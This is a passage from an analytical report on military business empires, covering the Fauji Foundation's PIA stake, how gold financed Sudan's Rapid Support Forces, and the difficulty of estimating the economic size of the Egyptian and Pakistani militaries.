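Elected politicians voted to give Munir these powers, and the amendment gave the army no new revenue. Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan’s Military Consolidation Under Munir Faces Critical Challenges* (2026) argues that the regime is betting it can turn international legitimacy into stability at home. Success depends on how the regime manages the economy and domestic grievances, and company profits alone are not enough for that.

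### Fauji money in the national airline

The government auctioned 75 percent of Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) in December 2025. Fauji Fertiliser had qualified to bid but withdrew before the bids came in. Dawn's *Fauji Fertiliser Company joins winning consortium after PIA auction* (2025) reports that the company decided the day after the auction to join the winning group, led by Arif Habib Corporation, as the rules allowed.

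A possible rival had thus become the winner's partner, which might have kept the price down, but the bidding was still competitive. Nizami (2026) reported in *Arif Habib Consortium Offers Rs 45 Billion for Remaining 25% PIA Shares* that Arif Habib's group raised its offer from 115 billion to 135 billion rupees to beat a group led by Lucky Cement, which stopped at 134 billion. The government's minimum was 100 billion.

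In March 2026, a cabinet committee approved Fauji Fertiliser's purchase of 33.99 percent of PIA Equity Limited, according to The Patriot. If the buyers hold their 75 percent stake in the airline through that company, Fauji Fertiliser's indirect share is about a quarter. The buyers took control on 29 June (Khan 2026, *PIA handed over to investor consortium after first financial closing*).

Nearly 125 billion rupees of the price goes into the airline and only about 10 billion to the treasury, according to Geo News' *Privatisation Commission approves Fauji Fertiliser's entry into PIA buyout consortium*. PIA had been losing roughly 50 billion a year. Fauji Fertiliser has therefore taken a commercial risk, and the purchase will bring it rent only if the government later favours the airline, for example with protected routes or cheap credit.

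The Foundation has also been expanding within Pakistan. Bilal (2026), in *Fauji Foundation to Take Control of These 2 PSX Listed Insurance Companies*, reported in July that it was set to take control of two insurers with the Askari name, which the Army Welfare Trust uses for its businesses. In November, the Foundation bought almost 20 percent of the operator of the Pearl-Continental hotels for 6.55 billion rupees, according to Daily Pakistan's *Fauji Foundation buys Nearly 20% Stake in Pearl-Continental Hotels Operator* (2026).

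A proposed deal with the United Arab Emirates would tie the Foundation more closely to the state's finances. ThePrint reported that Pakistan was letting the Emirates acquire a stake worth about $1 billion in the Foundation, while hoping for more time to repay $2 billion in loans. A charitable trust has no shares to sell, so the stake would have to be in its companies. If the Emirates paid by cancelling government debt, either the treasury would owe the Foundation for the shares, or the Foundation would be using veterans' assets to pay the government's debt.

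### Who pays for the army?

Pakistan's 2025/26 budget gave the armed forces 2.55 trillion rupees and another 742 billion for military pensions. The Foundation's share of the Fauji Fertiliser and Mari profits, roughly 60 billion, equals about 2 percent of the combined total, and the companies do not pay out all their profits as dividends. ThePrint cites an estimate of $5.9 billion for the Foundation's entire net worth. If the Foundation sold everything at that value, it could cover the defence budget for less than eight months.

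The other foundations, the contractors and the housing authorities add to this income, but they would have to earn many times as much as the Fauji Foundation to replace treasury funding. The government also spends far more on military pensions in a single year, from taxes and borrowing, than the 16 billion rupees the Foundation claimed to have spent on welfare since it began, which weakens the army's argument that its businesses are needed to support retired soldiers.

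The army nevertheless avoids much of the bargaining that Bates and Lien describe. Elected politicians set the taxes, face the protests and negotiate with the IMF. The IMF approved a $7 billion loan in 2024, which *Elite Capture is The Real Issue Plaguing Pakistan's Economy* (Sheikh, 2024) counts as the country's 24th bailout. When taxpayers or lenders demand concessions, the civilian government has to make them. The army keeps its share of the budget through its power over that government, but only as long as the civilians can raise the money.

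## How did gold make Sudan's Rapid Support Forces self-financing?

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of militias that Sudan's government used against rebels. On 15 April 2023 the RSF went to war with the regular army. Three days later the finance ministry stopped paying RSF salaries, but the force kept fighting and paid its main commanders in cash, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2024). Unlike Pakistan's army, which could not have lasted long without its budget, the RSF could do without the treasury, mainly because of gold. But it still needed foreign buyers and probably a foreign government's support.

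### From oil to gold

Omar al-Bashir, a general who took power in a coup in 1989, faced a rebellion in Darfur in 2003. Mobilising the army was expensive, so his government outsourced the fighting to militias, made up largely of landless camel herders whom the research group Small Arms Survey (2025) counts among the most marginalised people in Darfur. In 2013 the government organised some of these militiamen into the RSF under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former camel trader known as Hemedti.

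Sudan lost two-thirds of its oil revenue, the state's main income, when South Sudan became independent in 2011, according to *Gold and the war in Sudan* (Soliman and Baldo, 2025), a study for the London institute Chatham House. Gold prices had risen sharply, and gold soon replaced oil as the main source of foreign currency.

Oil had come from a few fields through government-controlled pipelines, so Bashir could collect the money centrally and share it among his supporters. Gold was much harder to tax. More than a million Sudanese dig for it by hand or with simple machines, across 12 of the country's 18 states, and a small amount is valuable and easy to hide. A ministry could not collect royalties at every pit, but an armed group could take a share wherever it had men. Bashir gave mining concessions to the army, the intelligence service and loyal militias. This let him reward them without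 spending budget money, but it also gave them income that he could not easily take back.

### Jebel Amer and the Dagalo family

Jebel Amer, in North Darfur, was one of the centres of the gold rush that began in 2012. The field covered about 26 square kilometres, produced an estimated 15 tonnes a year and attracted up to 100,000 migrant workers. Bashir's government first controlled it through another militia leader, Musa Hilal, whom the RSF later drove out. Soliman and Baldo date the takeover from 2013, but the more usual date is November 2017, when the RSF arrested Hilal.

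If the later date is right, the RSF seized the field after its best years. Soliman and Baldo put annual output in 2017 and 2018 at only 14 to 17 kilograms, too little to cover operating costs. Yet the UN Panel cites reports that the RSF, whose main company was Al-Junaid, exported gold worth $30 million in four weeks of 2018. That is about 0.7 tonnes, some forty times the field's reported annual output. The output figure may cover only part of the site, but Al-Junaid had probably also begun to earn its money from trading gold bought elsewhere. The Panel found that the RSF controlled most of Sudan's gold trade by 2023, although Darfur produced only a small percentage of the country's gold.

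Al-Junaid is a private company founded in 2009. In July 2021 Hemedti's brother Abdelrahim, the RSF's deputy commander, owned half of it, and a man believed to be a relative owned the other half. The RSF guarded the company's plants at Jebel Amer and kept police and inspectors out. The RSF was legally a government force, but the profits it protected belonged to its commander's family. Myanmar's MEHL, by contrast, pays dividends to hundreds of thousands of soldiers and veterans.

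The UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan received information on up to 50 companies that helped fund the RSF, and confirmed who owned several of them. Estimates of the value of Al-Junaid's holdings vary too widely to be much use, from the panel's "several million dollars" to the $5–10 billion given by people it interviewed.

Hemedti became deputy head of state after Bashir's fall in 2019 and offered to return gold areas to the government. The campaign group Global Witness called this a step in the right direction if the handover was transparent. According to Soliman and Baldo, the government gave Hemedti's family $250 million in payments and exemptions for the Jebel Amer gold field, which was by then nearly worthless to its operator. This included $50 million in cash, up to $50 million in tax and royalty relief, and 34 percent of Sudamin, the state company with a monopoly on importing the mercury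 and cyanide that other miners needed.

### Fighters for Yemen

From 2015, Sudan sent soldiers and RSF fighters to Yemen to support the Saudi-led coalition. The Gulf states paid for them, and the commanders of both forces travelled to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to coordinate the deployments. Hemedti therefore gained foreign contacts as well as money.

It is unclear how much the RSF's leaders kept. Hemedti claimed in 2019 that he had deposited $1 billion with Sudan's central bank to help stabilise the economy, according to the investigative group The Sentry (2025). But the UAE's recorded gold imports from all sellers in Sudan were only $1.17 billion that year. If the deposit was real, Hemedti probably used several years' savings, money from the Yemen war or other foreign funds, as well as gold.

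### From the pit to Dubai

Miners have their ore ground to powder and use mercury to separate the gold. Soliman and Baldo report that traditional methods recover at most 30 percent of it, leaving the rest in the waste. A plant that treats the waste with cyanide can recover much of what remains. Al-Junaid had a monopoly on this treatment at Jebel Amer, so it could profit from the work of thousands of miners without employing them or seizing the gold they had already extracted.

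The RSF also forces miners in its territory to accept its protection and, in return, sell their gold through its channels. Without competing buyers, it can pay them well below the export price, and the difference works like a tax. Some RSF units mine gold themselves. Before the war, the RSF operated near Hashaba, now North Darfur's largest mining site, through unregistered companies that paid the government no tax. The RSF's most important mines are now at Songo in South Darfur, where Al-Junaid has a processing plant.

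Smugglers take much of North Darfur's gold through Chad. Gold from Songo reportedly crosses into South Sudan and goes by road or air to Juba, then to Entebbe in Uganda and on to the UAE. South Sudan's officials may tolerate this partly because their country exports its oil through pipelines that cross land held by the RSF and by the army. Passing through a third country can give the gold a new official origin.

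Refiners in Dubai can melt Sudanese gold together with gold from elsewhere, leaving buyers little chance of identifying it. The UAE sends refined gold to markets such as Switzerland, India and China. Nearly 29 tonnes of the gold smuggled into the UAE in 2024 came from Sudan, according to a study by the Swiss aid group Swissaid, reported in Boston 25 News' *Gold smuggled from war zones entered the UAE despite new regulations*. That total does not separate RSF gold from gold mined in the army's territory.

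The US Treasury said in 2025 that the company AZ Gold had bought Sudanese gold for the RSF and taken it to Dubai. According to the Sudan Tribune, the Treasury said Hemedti's younger brother Algoney had access to the company's UAE bank account, which held millions of dollars.

### Vehicles, wages and recruits

Documents that Global Witness published in 2019 show how the RSF could turn money in Dubai into equipment. An RSF spreadsheet records $40 million spent in early 2019 on more than 1,000 vehicles, satellite phones, computers and other goods. Tradive General Trading, a UAE company that Algoney controlled, sent millions of dollars to the RSF's bank account. Global Witness' *How the RSF got their 4x4 Technicals* (technicals are pickup trucks with mounted guns) reports that two suppliers confirmed sales to Tradive. About one tonne of gold was worth $40 million at the time, so a mobile desert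 force did not need a huge income.

The RSF also used its money to pay salaries, run media campaigns and buy the support of other armed groups. In South Darfur it gave traditional leaders cars, money and sometimes military ranks in return for several hundred recruits from each community. It still depended on these communities for men and local knowledge.

Some of the RSF's funds came from the state. In March 2023, weeks before the war, the central bank transferred $50 million to Al Khaleej Bank, which had been majority-owned by people and companies linked to the RSF since 2019. Early in the war, the RSF captured Khartoum's gold refinery, which held an estimated 1.3 tonnes of unrefined gold. Soliman and Baldo value it at $150 million, but even pure gold of that weight was worth only about $85 million at the time. RSF fighters also looted homes and banks and charged convoys for safe passage.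 UN experts estimated that the force looted $14.6 million worth of gum arabic, a food additive, in six months, according to Middle East Eye's *Looted gum arabic and gold fuelling RSF in Sudan's civil war*.

Estimates of the RSF's wartime gold income differ widely. The UN Panel suggested that the areas it controlled produced about 10 tonnes in 2024, worth $860 million. Soliman and Baldo think the RSF's plants could have produced at most one tonne, worth about $86 million, and doubt that Al-Junaid bought the other nine from independent miners. In January 2024, gold smugglers and Al-Junaid employees told Darfur 24 (2024) that the RSF might be earning around $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, more than twice the Panel's figure. That would require far more gold than the known plants can process, although the smugglers and employees may know the trade well.

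### The Emirati denials

If the UAE gives the RSF weapons, the RSF does not have to pay for everything with gold. The UN Panel called allegations that the UAE had supplied the RSF through Chad "credible", according to Mining Weekly's *Gold riches fuel Sudan militia’s war to rule nation, UN says*. Soliman and Baldo cite reports of drones, anti-aircraft missiles, mortars and ammunition.

The UAE denies arming the RSF. It says its activity at Amdjarass, a town in eastern Chad with an airstrip, served a field hospital for refugees. Sudan's army-led government accused the UAE of complicity in genocide before the International Court of Justice in March 2025, but the court dismissed the case two months later for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the evidence.

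The evidence that the Emirati government supplies the RSF with weapons comes from witnesses, flights and the weapons themselves. Gold sales in Dubai do not prove it, since private traders could buy the gold without official help. If the Emirati government does supply weapons, the RSF depends on the UAE even though it is independent of Sudan's treasury.

### The army's companies

The regular army had been in business longer than the RSF. Its Defense Industries System makes weapons and owns civilian companies. One of them, Sudan Master Technology, received 70 percent of a gold exploration block in Red Sea state in 2012, along with broad exemptions from taxes, customs, procurement rules and public audits. In 2018 Bashir ordered the mining ministry to give the state's remaining 30 percent to Meroe Gold, which belonged to Russia's Wagner network of mercenaries and businesses.

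Another army company, Aswar, sold Wagner's local investment firm help with visas, weapons and military flights. It received a $200,000 "goodwill fee" and $100,000 a month, according to an investigation that Soliman and Baldo cite. This income came from the army's power to grant permission, much like the fees that Egypt's army earns from land.

After the 2021 coup, the RSF's expansion in gold alarmed army commanders, who then increased their own production. Army divisions in Atbara and Dardeib leased parts of their military areas to businessmen who extracted gold with cyanide in open ponds, which led to protests over the health risks.

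Clingendael's *To stop the war in Sudan bankrupt the warlords* (2023) cites some estimates that the two forces' company networks made up as much as 80 percent of Sudan's economic activity. That is hard to believe of an economy with so many small farmers, herders and miners. Many of the army's companies had their headquarters or assets in Khartoum, and the UN Panel found that the army companies' profits fell after fighting began there. By the end of 2023 the army relied largely on wealthy businessmen to finance its military capability.

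### The attempt at civilian control

Abdalla Hamdok became prime minister in 2019 and tried to bring all state companies, including military ones, under the finance ministry. His government wanted independent audits and set up a committee to recover assets that Bashir's supporters had taken corruptly. It also replaced Sudan's several official exchange rates with one. Under the old system, security agencies had profited from access to cheap dollars, as favoured importers can in Myanmar.

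The generals who controlled the companies were also Hamdok's partners in government. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the army's commander, headed the Sovereignty Council, with Hemedti as his deputy. Hamdok had no armed force that could enforce an audit against them. He also had little leverage over the RSF, because Hemedti's family privately owned its main business, which did not depend on the government's budget.

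Burhan and Hemedti overthrew him together on 25 October 2021. *Breaking the Bank* (2022), a report by the research group C4ADS, attributes the coup to a "deep state" with vast financial resources. Soliman and Baldo call the threat to those financial interests a major factor. But the generals had other reasons to keep power. A civilian was due to take over the chair of the Sovereignty Council, and a civilian government might have prosecuted them for past killings, including the massacre of protesters in Khartoum in June 2019. Losing office would have endangered both their money and their freedom, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

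### Did separate funding cause the war?

Competition between the army and the RSF explains the war better than it explains the 2021 coup, which they carried out together. Soliman and Baldo argue that rivalry in gold, livestock, farming and banking strained relations and created the conditions for the fighting. In their account, each commander feared that the other would use new income to become stronger.

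The planned merger of the army and the RSF explains the timing better. In December 2022, Burhan, Hemedti and civilian parties signed a framework agreement that was supposed to restore civilian government and bring the RSF into the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in two years, while the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed over who would command the RSF in the meantime. The UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan found that these talks worsened tensions that had been building since late 2022, and that both sides were recruiting extensively in Darfur. In February and March 2023, the RSF sent young men from the region to camps around Khartoum.

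Merging with the army would have put Hemedti's men under Burhan and left his family's mines and companies without their own armed protection. Hemedti could refuse because the army had no quick way to cut off his funds. If the RSF had depended on salaries alone, the finance ministry's decision of 18 April might have forced it to negotiate within months.

Separate income did not make war inevitable. The army and the RSF both earned their own money for years under Bashir, who shared out profitable deals so that neither became too strong. He had built up rival forces partly to protect himself against a coup, and after his fall nobody had authority over both commanders. Pakistan's air force and navy also have their own foundations, but the treasury pays their wages, and they have never fought the army over business. Separate income seems most dangerous when each force also has its own recruits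 and weapons and nobody can restrain their commanders. But Sudan is only one case, and suspected Emirati support for the RSF makes it harder to isolate the effect of gold.

### Gold, territory and sanctions in late 2026

The RSF controls gold-producing areas in Darfur and Kordofan, according to UN experts cited by Boston 25 News. In October 2025 it captured El Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur. The army retook Khartoum in March 2025 and still holds the north and east, which contain Sudan's largest gold-producing areas. In July 2026 the two sides were fighting around El Obeid, in North Kordofan (McElroy, 2026, *UK targets gold trade funding Sudan war in sanctions push*).

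Western governments first sanctioned particular companies. The United States listed Al-Junaid in 2023, and the European Union followed in January 2024 with Al-Junaid, Tradive and another RSF supplier, along with three companies tied to the army. On 16 July 2026 Britain sanctioned 11 people and businesses suspected of links to networks that finance the RSF and the army, according to Channels Television's *UK Unveils Sanctions Against Sudan Gold Networks* (2026). That week, Diarra's *EU Targets Sudan's War Chest with Ban on Gold Exports* (2026) reported that the EU had banned all imports of Sudanese gold.

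The ban will be hard to enforce against gold that refiners have already melted in Dubai. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, imported 420 tonnes of gold from the UAE in 2025, up from 155 tonnes in 2024. *The Gold Nile*, by the law firm Steptoe, predicts that Western governments will stop short of the measures needed to significantly disrupt the Rapid Support Forces' funding.

Sanctions may nevertheless have narrowed the RSF's sources of income. Geeska's *New report uncovers RSF-linked UAE business empire* says that the family's businesses once included cattle, construction, banking and tourism, but that the RSF now depends almost entirely on gold smuggled from Darfur through companies in the UAE. That would make the force very vulnerable if the Emirati government closed those companies. Higher gold prices have helped the RSF. At about $4,000 an ounce in July 2026, 10 tonnes of gold were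 worth almost $1.3 billion, about 50% more than the Panel's estimate for the same quantity in 2024.

The army depends on the UAE too. It has tried to divert gold through Egypt, but smugglers handle much of that trade, and traders in Egypt resell some of the gold to the UAE. In 2024, almost 97 percent of official gold exports from army-held areas went to the UAE. Sudan's army-led government also relies on Emirati banks to pay for imports such as fuel.

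Alliance Mining, often described as Sudan's largest gold producer, operates in army territory and belongs to Emiral Resources, a Dubai-based company. Ayin Network's *Sudan's Lead Gold Producer and the UAE* (2026) reports that most of Alliance's exports still reach the UAE directly or indirectly. Researchers and local miners told the outlet that senior officers help run all gold mining in the army's areas. Emiral denies that it is connected to the Emirati government or funds military activities.

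## How large are these economies, and how can anyone tell?

Estimates of the RSF's wartime gold income run from less than $100 million to $1.8 billion a year. Claims about the Egyptian army's share of the economy vary even more, from 1 percent to 60 percent. Secrecy explains part of the variation, but the estimates also measure different things, so two very different figures for the same army can both be correct.

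### Turnover, assets, value added and profit

In an invented example, an army owns half of a cement company whose plant, quarry and trucks are worth 2,000 million pounds. In a year the company sells cement for 1,000 million and spends 700 million on fuel, materials and other firms' services, so its value added is 300 million. After subtracting 180 million for wages and 70 million for interest and wear on the machines, it has a profit of 50 million. If the company pays out half its profit as dividends, the army receives 12.5 million.

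Writers could truthfully describe this as a military business worth 2 billion pounds or as one that brings the army 12.5 million a year. Only the value added can properly be compared with GDP, which is the sum of all value added in a country. Adding up turnover counts some production several times. If an army quarry sells stone to an army cement plant, which sells cement to an army road builder, the price of the stone is part of all three firms' sales.

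Writers also disagree about which firms to include. Sayigh warned in 2019 that high estimates for Egypt lump together army-owned firms, the much larger number of other state and private firms that employ retired officers, and the army's power to charge for licences and land use.

Even an accurate production figure can be a poor guide to income. In 2026 Sayigh attributed about 91 percent of the Egyptian military's civilian production to activities outside property and farming, mostly carried out by its registered companies. Yet he thinks these companies together earn considerably less than the agencies that manage land.

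### Egypt: from 1 percent to 60 percent

In October 2016, President Sisi put the army's economic activities at no more than 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. That December, he raised the estimate to 1.5 to 2 percent. Arab News' *Egypt’s Sissi says military accounts for 1.5-2 percent of economy* (2016) converts the second estimate to between $2.39 billion and $4.26 billion a year. Sayigh gets $3.32 billion to $6.64 billion by applying 1 to 2 percent to the IMF's GDP figure for 2015–2016. His amounts are higher mainly because the Egyptian pound lost about half its dollar value in November 2016.

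Some outlets misreported Sisi's claim. Enterprise's *Military accounts for 1.5-2% of GDP, says Sisi* (2016) put the army's share at $160–213 billion, the size of Egypt's whole economy. Amwal Al Ghad's *Military accounts for 1.5-2% of Egypt's economy* made the same mistake in pounds. These amounts are at least fifty times larger than the share Sisi claimed.

Sayigh judges Sisi's figure close to the truth, though Sisi had an obvious reason to give a low one. He finds it plausible that the defence ministry records all its income, including money from outside the state budget, and gives the president the totals. Those totals would still miss some money. Sayigh later reported that branches of the armed forces informally divide up stretches of highway and collect off-the-book payments from investors there.

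The low estimates are also less independent of each other than they look. Orient XXI's *Egypt. The Army's Cheap Dodges* puts the military industry at $3–6 billion, or 1 to 2 percent of GDP. But the article is a review of Sayigh's study, and Sayigh took his percentages from Sisi and defence officials.

Many of the high estimates spread after Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011. That month the World Socialist Web Site (2011) reported that Paul Sullivan, a professor at the US National Defense University, thought military conglomerates probably accounted for 10 to 15 percent of Egypt's $210 billion economy. It attributed the range of 5 to 40 percent to Robert Springborg of the US Naval Postgraduate School, but he was describing how much estimates differed, so the 40 percent figure is not his own estimate.

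Other figures were openly guesses. According to MERIP's *Egypt's Generals and Transnational Capital* (2012), the New York Times pressed the exiled former trade minister Rashid Muhammad Rashid for a number, and he offered "less than 10 percent". In Eurasia Review's *Egypt*, the analyst Nicola Pedde said in a single sentence that the data were a state secret and that the armed forces controlled an estimated 25 to 40 percent of GDP.

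Some of the information was also old. In *Egypt's Military Sector of the Economy* (2011), the editor of The Middle East Journal admitted that he had helped to spread the view that the army's share might be a third of the economy. Much of his experience of the subject dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s. He was responding to Wright's *Egyptian military myths and reality* (2011), which argued that two favourite examples of military business had unusual origins. The army bottled mineral water at the Siwa oasis because it already controlled that border area, and arms factories made washing machines because the collapse of a joint Arab weapons project had left them with spare capacity.

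Sayigh calls the claims of 25, 40 or 60 percent "highly inflated" and says that none specifies whether it refers to annual production or assets. The claims also conflict with an estimate, cited by Sayigh in 2026, that private business produces about 75 percent of Egypt's GDP. That leaves about 25 percent for the whole state, including ministries, schools and the Suez Canal. An army that produced 40 percent would have to own a large part of the private sector as well.

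The same source allows a rough estimate. The three main military conglomerates make up around 10 percent of the state bodies that deliver civilian goods and services. If they were of average size, and if such bodies produced the state's entire 25 percent share of GDP, the conglomerates would account for 2.5 percent of GDP. Both assumptions are crude, but the result is much closer to Sisi's figure than to Pedde's.

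In a review of Sayigh, Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute objects that the army's share must be several times larger once its many joint ventures are added, but he gives no calculation. Counting the whole of a joint venture would also credit the army with its partners' production. His stronger argument is that GDP shares do not measure the army's power over land and building materials, which lets it stop a project without producing anything.

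The best-supported estimate is that Egypt's military itself produces a few percent of GDP. Sayigh thought in 2019 that the construction boom had added at most one percentage point.

### Pakistan: a share of GDP that measures assets

The most frequently repeated figure for Pakistan comes from Ayesha Siddiqa, who valued "military capital" at more than 6 percent of GDP, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch -- Military Inc*. Capital is a stock of assets, while GDP is one year's production, so the figure does not mean that the army produces that share of Pakistan's output.

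Pakistan's GDP was roughly $150 billion in 2007, when the book came out, so 6 percent was about $9 billion. If assets of that value earned 10 percent a year, the income would have been $0.9 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP. Because Siddiqa also counts land and jobs given to individual officers, some of that income would have gone to them instead of to the army.

Later estimates are higher, but they too measure assets. *Pakistan's powerful military enterprise* (2023), an explainer from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), counts more than 50 commercial entities worth 30 billion Australian dollars in 2016 and puts the military's commercial assets at over 39.8 billion in 2023 (about 26 billion US dollars at the time). Euromoney's *Pakistan* similarly cites "conservative estimates" of more than $25 billion. The UTS total includes public sector organisations and property ventures, and property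 can rise in value without earning more.

The Fauji Foundation's finances allow a rough estimate of how much income military assets produce. The foundation's share of the profits of its two biggest earners is about 60 billion rupees, less than 4 percent of its estimated net worth of $5.9 billion. At the same rate, $25 billion in assets would earn about $0.9 billion a year, or around 8 percent of what Pakistan's 2025/26 budget provides for the armed forces and military pensions. The true percentage could be very different, because housing authorities may earn a much higher or lower return than fertiliser companies.

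### Registers, leaks, contracts and interviews

Company registers show which firms exist and who sits on their boards. Sayigh combined them with military company websites, the official gazette and officials' statements to map Egypt's military economy. Registers can miss businesses that officers run through relatives, and they omit the Armed Forces Land Projects Agency because it is part of the defence ministry, not a registered company. A researcher who used only registers would find about a hundred companies but overlook some of the bodies that probably earn the most.

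Officials' statements are unreliable even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Egyptian officers often use the terms output, turnover and profit interchangeably. Egypt's Ministry of Military Production gave contradictory figures for its annual turnover in 2014–2017, which Sayigh takes as a sign that the military has trouble keeping its own accounts.

Leaked accounts can show who received the money, as the MEHL shareholder report did for Myanmar's military units. But a leak covers only certain years and one organisation, and outsiders can misread it, as Amnesty did when it converted MEHL's dividends at the official exchange rate.

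Budgets and contracts are better evidence of what the state spends than of what the army keeps. In Egypt, the public may know how much the government budget allocates to a project in total, but not how much went to private contractors or how much the state still owes them. Projects under bodies that report directly to the president are not in the general budget. The Engineering Authority has published no comprehensive statistics since 2020.

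Even the army's basic budget can be uncertain. Time reported that the defence publisher Jane's estimated Egypt's military budget at about $5 billion, while an independent researcher thought actual spending might be four or five times as high. If the researcher is right, the difference is larger than Sisi's figure for the army's entire civilian economy.

Land records and satellite images can show how much desert an agency has irrigated, how fast a city is growing or where miners have dug new pits. They could help check, for example, the claim that Mustaqbal Misr controls half of Egypt's cultivated land. They cannot show who collects the rent, or whether the buyer of a flat has paid for it. The area the army controls is not enough to calculate its income either because, as Sayigh points out, desert land has no meaningful price until the state licenses it for use, and the army then captures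 only part of its value.

Interviews may be the only way to learn about payments that nobody records. Sayigh's 2019 study draws on interviews with several dozen Egyptians over eleven years, including retired officers, ministers and businessmen, whose names he withheld to protect them. Anonymous insiders can exaggerate, repeat the same rumour or remember their worst deals most clearly. For example, a contractor who lost money on an army project has reason to overstate the fee.

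### How much did the army earn from construction?

Uncertainty grows quickly when an estimate combines several sources, as with the fees that Egypt's army takes from construction. In October 2024, Sisi said that the state had spent 10 trillion pounds on projects in the first decade of his presidency, which Sayigh converts to $323 billion. Military agencies managed 25 percent of publicly funded construction in 2013–2018 and up to 38 percent in 2019–2020. Insiders say that the army keeps 5 to 35 percent of project budgets.

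If all 10 trillion pounds of spending went on construction, the army's fees would be that total multiplied by its share of the work and by the average fee. The table gives the results in trillions of pounds. The 15 percent row is an illustration, since nobody has published an average fee.

| Average fee | Military manages 25% | Military manages 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.375 | 0.57 |
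| 35% | 0.875 | 1.33 |

At Sayigh's exchange rate, the results range from about $4 billion to $43 billion over the decade, or $0.4 billion to $4.3 billion a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the fee, whose upper limit is seven times its lower limit, while the army's share of the work varies only by a factor of 1.5. A few dozen contracts that stated the fee would therefore improve the estimate far more than a better count of projects.

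The whole range is too high if some of the 10 trillion was spent on anything besides construction, such as machinery or land. If only half was spent on construction, the range falls to between 0.06 and 0.67 trillion. The calculation also assumes that the army's share stayed within the same limits after 2020. The top result is especially unlikely, because the army would have had to take the highest known fee on every project and manage 38 percent of the work throughout.

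These amounts are not profit either, because the Engineering Authority has to pay its own staff and equipment costs out of the fees. But the estimate leaves out land rents, road tolls and company profits, so it is not an upper limit on the army's total earnings.

### From tonnes of gold to net income

Researchers often estimate smuggling with mirror trade statistics, which compare what one country says it exported with what its partners say they imported. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sudan's customs record 20 tonnes of gold exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Emirati customs record 30 tonnes of imports from Sudan. The 10 missing tonnes would be worth almost $1.3 billion at the July 2026 price of about $4,000 an ounce.

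The amount smuggled may be smaller or larger than that gap. If 2 of the 10 tonnes left Sudan legally the previous December and arrived in January, only 8 are unexplained. If smugglers took another 12 tonnes through Chad and South Sudan, Emirati customs may have recorded them as those countries' gold. The smuggled total would then be 20 tonnes, twice the original gap. The comparison also misses any gold that neither side records.

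Differences in purity can also create a false gap, because a tonne of unrefined gold contains less than a tonne of pure metal. Once refiners in Dubai have melted Sudanese gold, the next importer may record it as Emirati.

In Sudan, an armed group's income from gold may be much smaller than the value of the gold trade. Swissaid traced nearly 29 tonnes of gold from Sudan to the UAE in 2024, worth about $2.5 billion at the UN Panel's price of $86 million a tonne. But that gold came from territory held by both sides in the war, and estimates for the RSF range from one tonne (Soliman and Baldo) to 10 tonnes (the UN Panel).

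The RSF also has costs. Suppose it keeps 60 percent of the export price on gold from its own plants, after paying for fuel, workers and cyanide, and 25 percent on gold it buys from miners. Using Soliman and Baldo's figure of one tonne, it would earn about $52 million. Using the Panel's figure of 10 tonnes, with one from its plants and nine from miners, it would earn about $245 million. That would be only 2 to 10 percent of the $2.5 billion trade.

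At the July 2026 price, the same tonnages and margins would yield about $77 million to $367 million. The margins are assumptions, and a force that can set the price at gunpoint may keep much more than 25 percent. Reliable prices from the mines would reduce this uncertainty, but better customs data would not.

### The Government Defence Integrity Index

The Government Defence Integrity Index helps in judging official figures, but it cannot measure how large a military economy is. Transparency International Defence & Security produces the index, which assesses how well institutions control corruption risks in defence finances, operations, personnel, politics and procurement. It covers both law and practice. The 2025 edition covers about 60 countries, and its first results came out in March 2026.

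Those results covered 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *High stakes and weak safeguards*, report an average score of 12 out of 100 for controls on military operations. They also find that defence oversight tends to become reactive or symbolic under military rule, when parliaments and auditors cannot get the information they need.

An army can score poorly on the index without owning many companies. MyJoyOnline's *Transparency International flags implementation gap in Ghana's defence accountability systems* reports that Ghana scored 27 for financial transparency and 30 for procurement. In the same report, Michael Ofori-Mensah, the index's head of research, stresses that the index assesses risk, not how much corruption has occurred. An army with large, properly audited companies could therefore score better than one with no businesses but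 a secret budget.

The assessments are most useful for showing where records will be missing. Ofori-Mensah and Clamadieu (2025) note that governments often keep part of their defence spending off-budget. Transparency International Defence & Security reports that in Niger, where soldiers seized power in July 2023, a 2024 law excluded all defence matters from the rules on public procurement, public accounting and taxes. Fewer defence contracts in Niger's records after 2024 would therefore not necessarily mean that the army was buying less.

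### Which amounts matter for independence?

Net income is a better measure of an army's independence than assets or turnover, because only net income can pay soldiers or buy support. If the treasury covers the losses of some military firms, as it does in Egypt, researchers have to subtract those payments from the profits of the others. Otherwise an army could appear more independent by shifting its losses to the government.

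It also matters who can spend the money, which a single national total doesn't show. A general who runs a pension fund may have to use its income for veterans, while the Dagalo family could spend Al-Junaid's profits on vehicles and recruits. Control can pass from an army to a president, as with Mustaqbal Misr, while the income stays the same.

If an army hands profits from foreign sales to the treasury, it loses control of that money, but the ruler may depend somewhat less on taxpayers. Fees that the treasury pays the army do not reduce his need for taxes. A few hundred million dollars from gold can therefore do more for a ruler's independence from taxpayers than the Egyptian army's income from public construction, which might reach $4.3 billion a year at most.

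## Do oil and mineral rents keep coup regimes in power?

Since about 1980, oil-rich countries have become democracies less than half as often as other countries. Researchers still dispute how much of this gap oil caused. There is less evidence that gold or uranium has the same effect. The main statistical studies pool coup regimes with monarchies and one-party states, so they do not show directly how rents affect coup regimes.

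### Democracy, the regime and the ruler

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three outcomes: a country failing to become a democracy, a regime staying in power, and a ruler keeping his office. Officers can replace a ruler without ending the regime, and a new dictatorship can replace an old one without the country becoming democratic. The table gives examples from oil-exporting countries.

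| Event | Did democracy follow? | Did the regime survive? | Did the ruler stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979: a revolution overthrows the shah | No | No | No |
| Nigeria, 1985: General Babangida removes General Buhari | No | Yes, the army still governed | No |
| Nigeria, 1999: the army hands power to an elected president | Yes | No | No |
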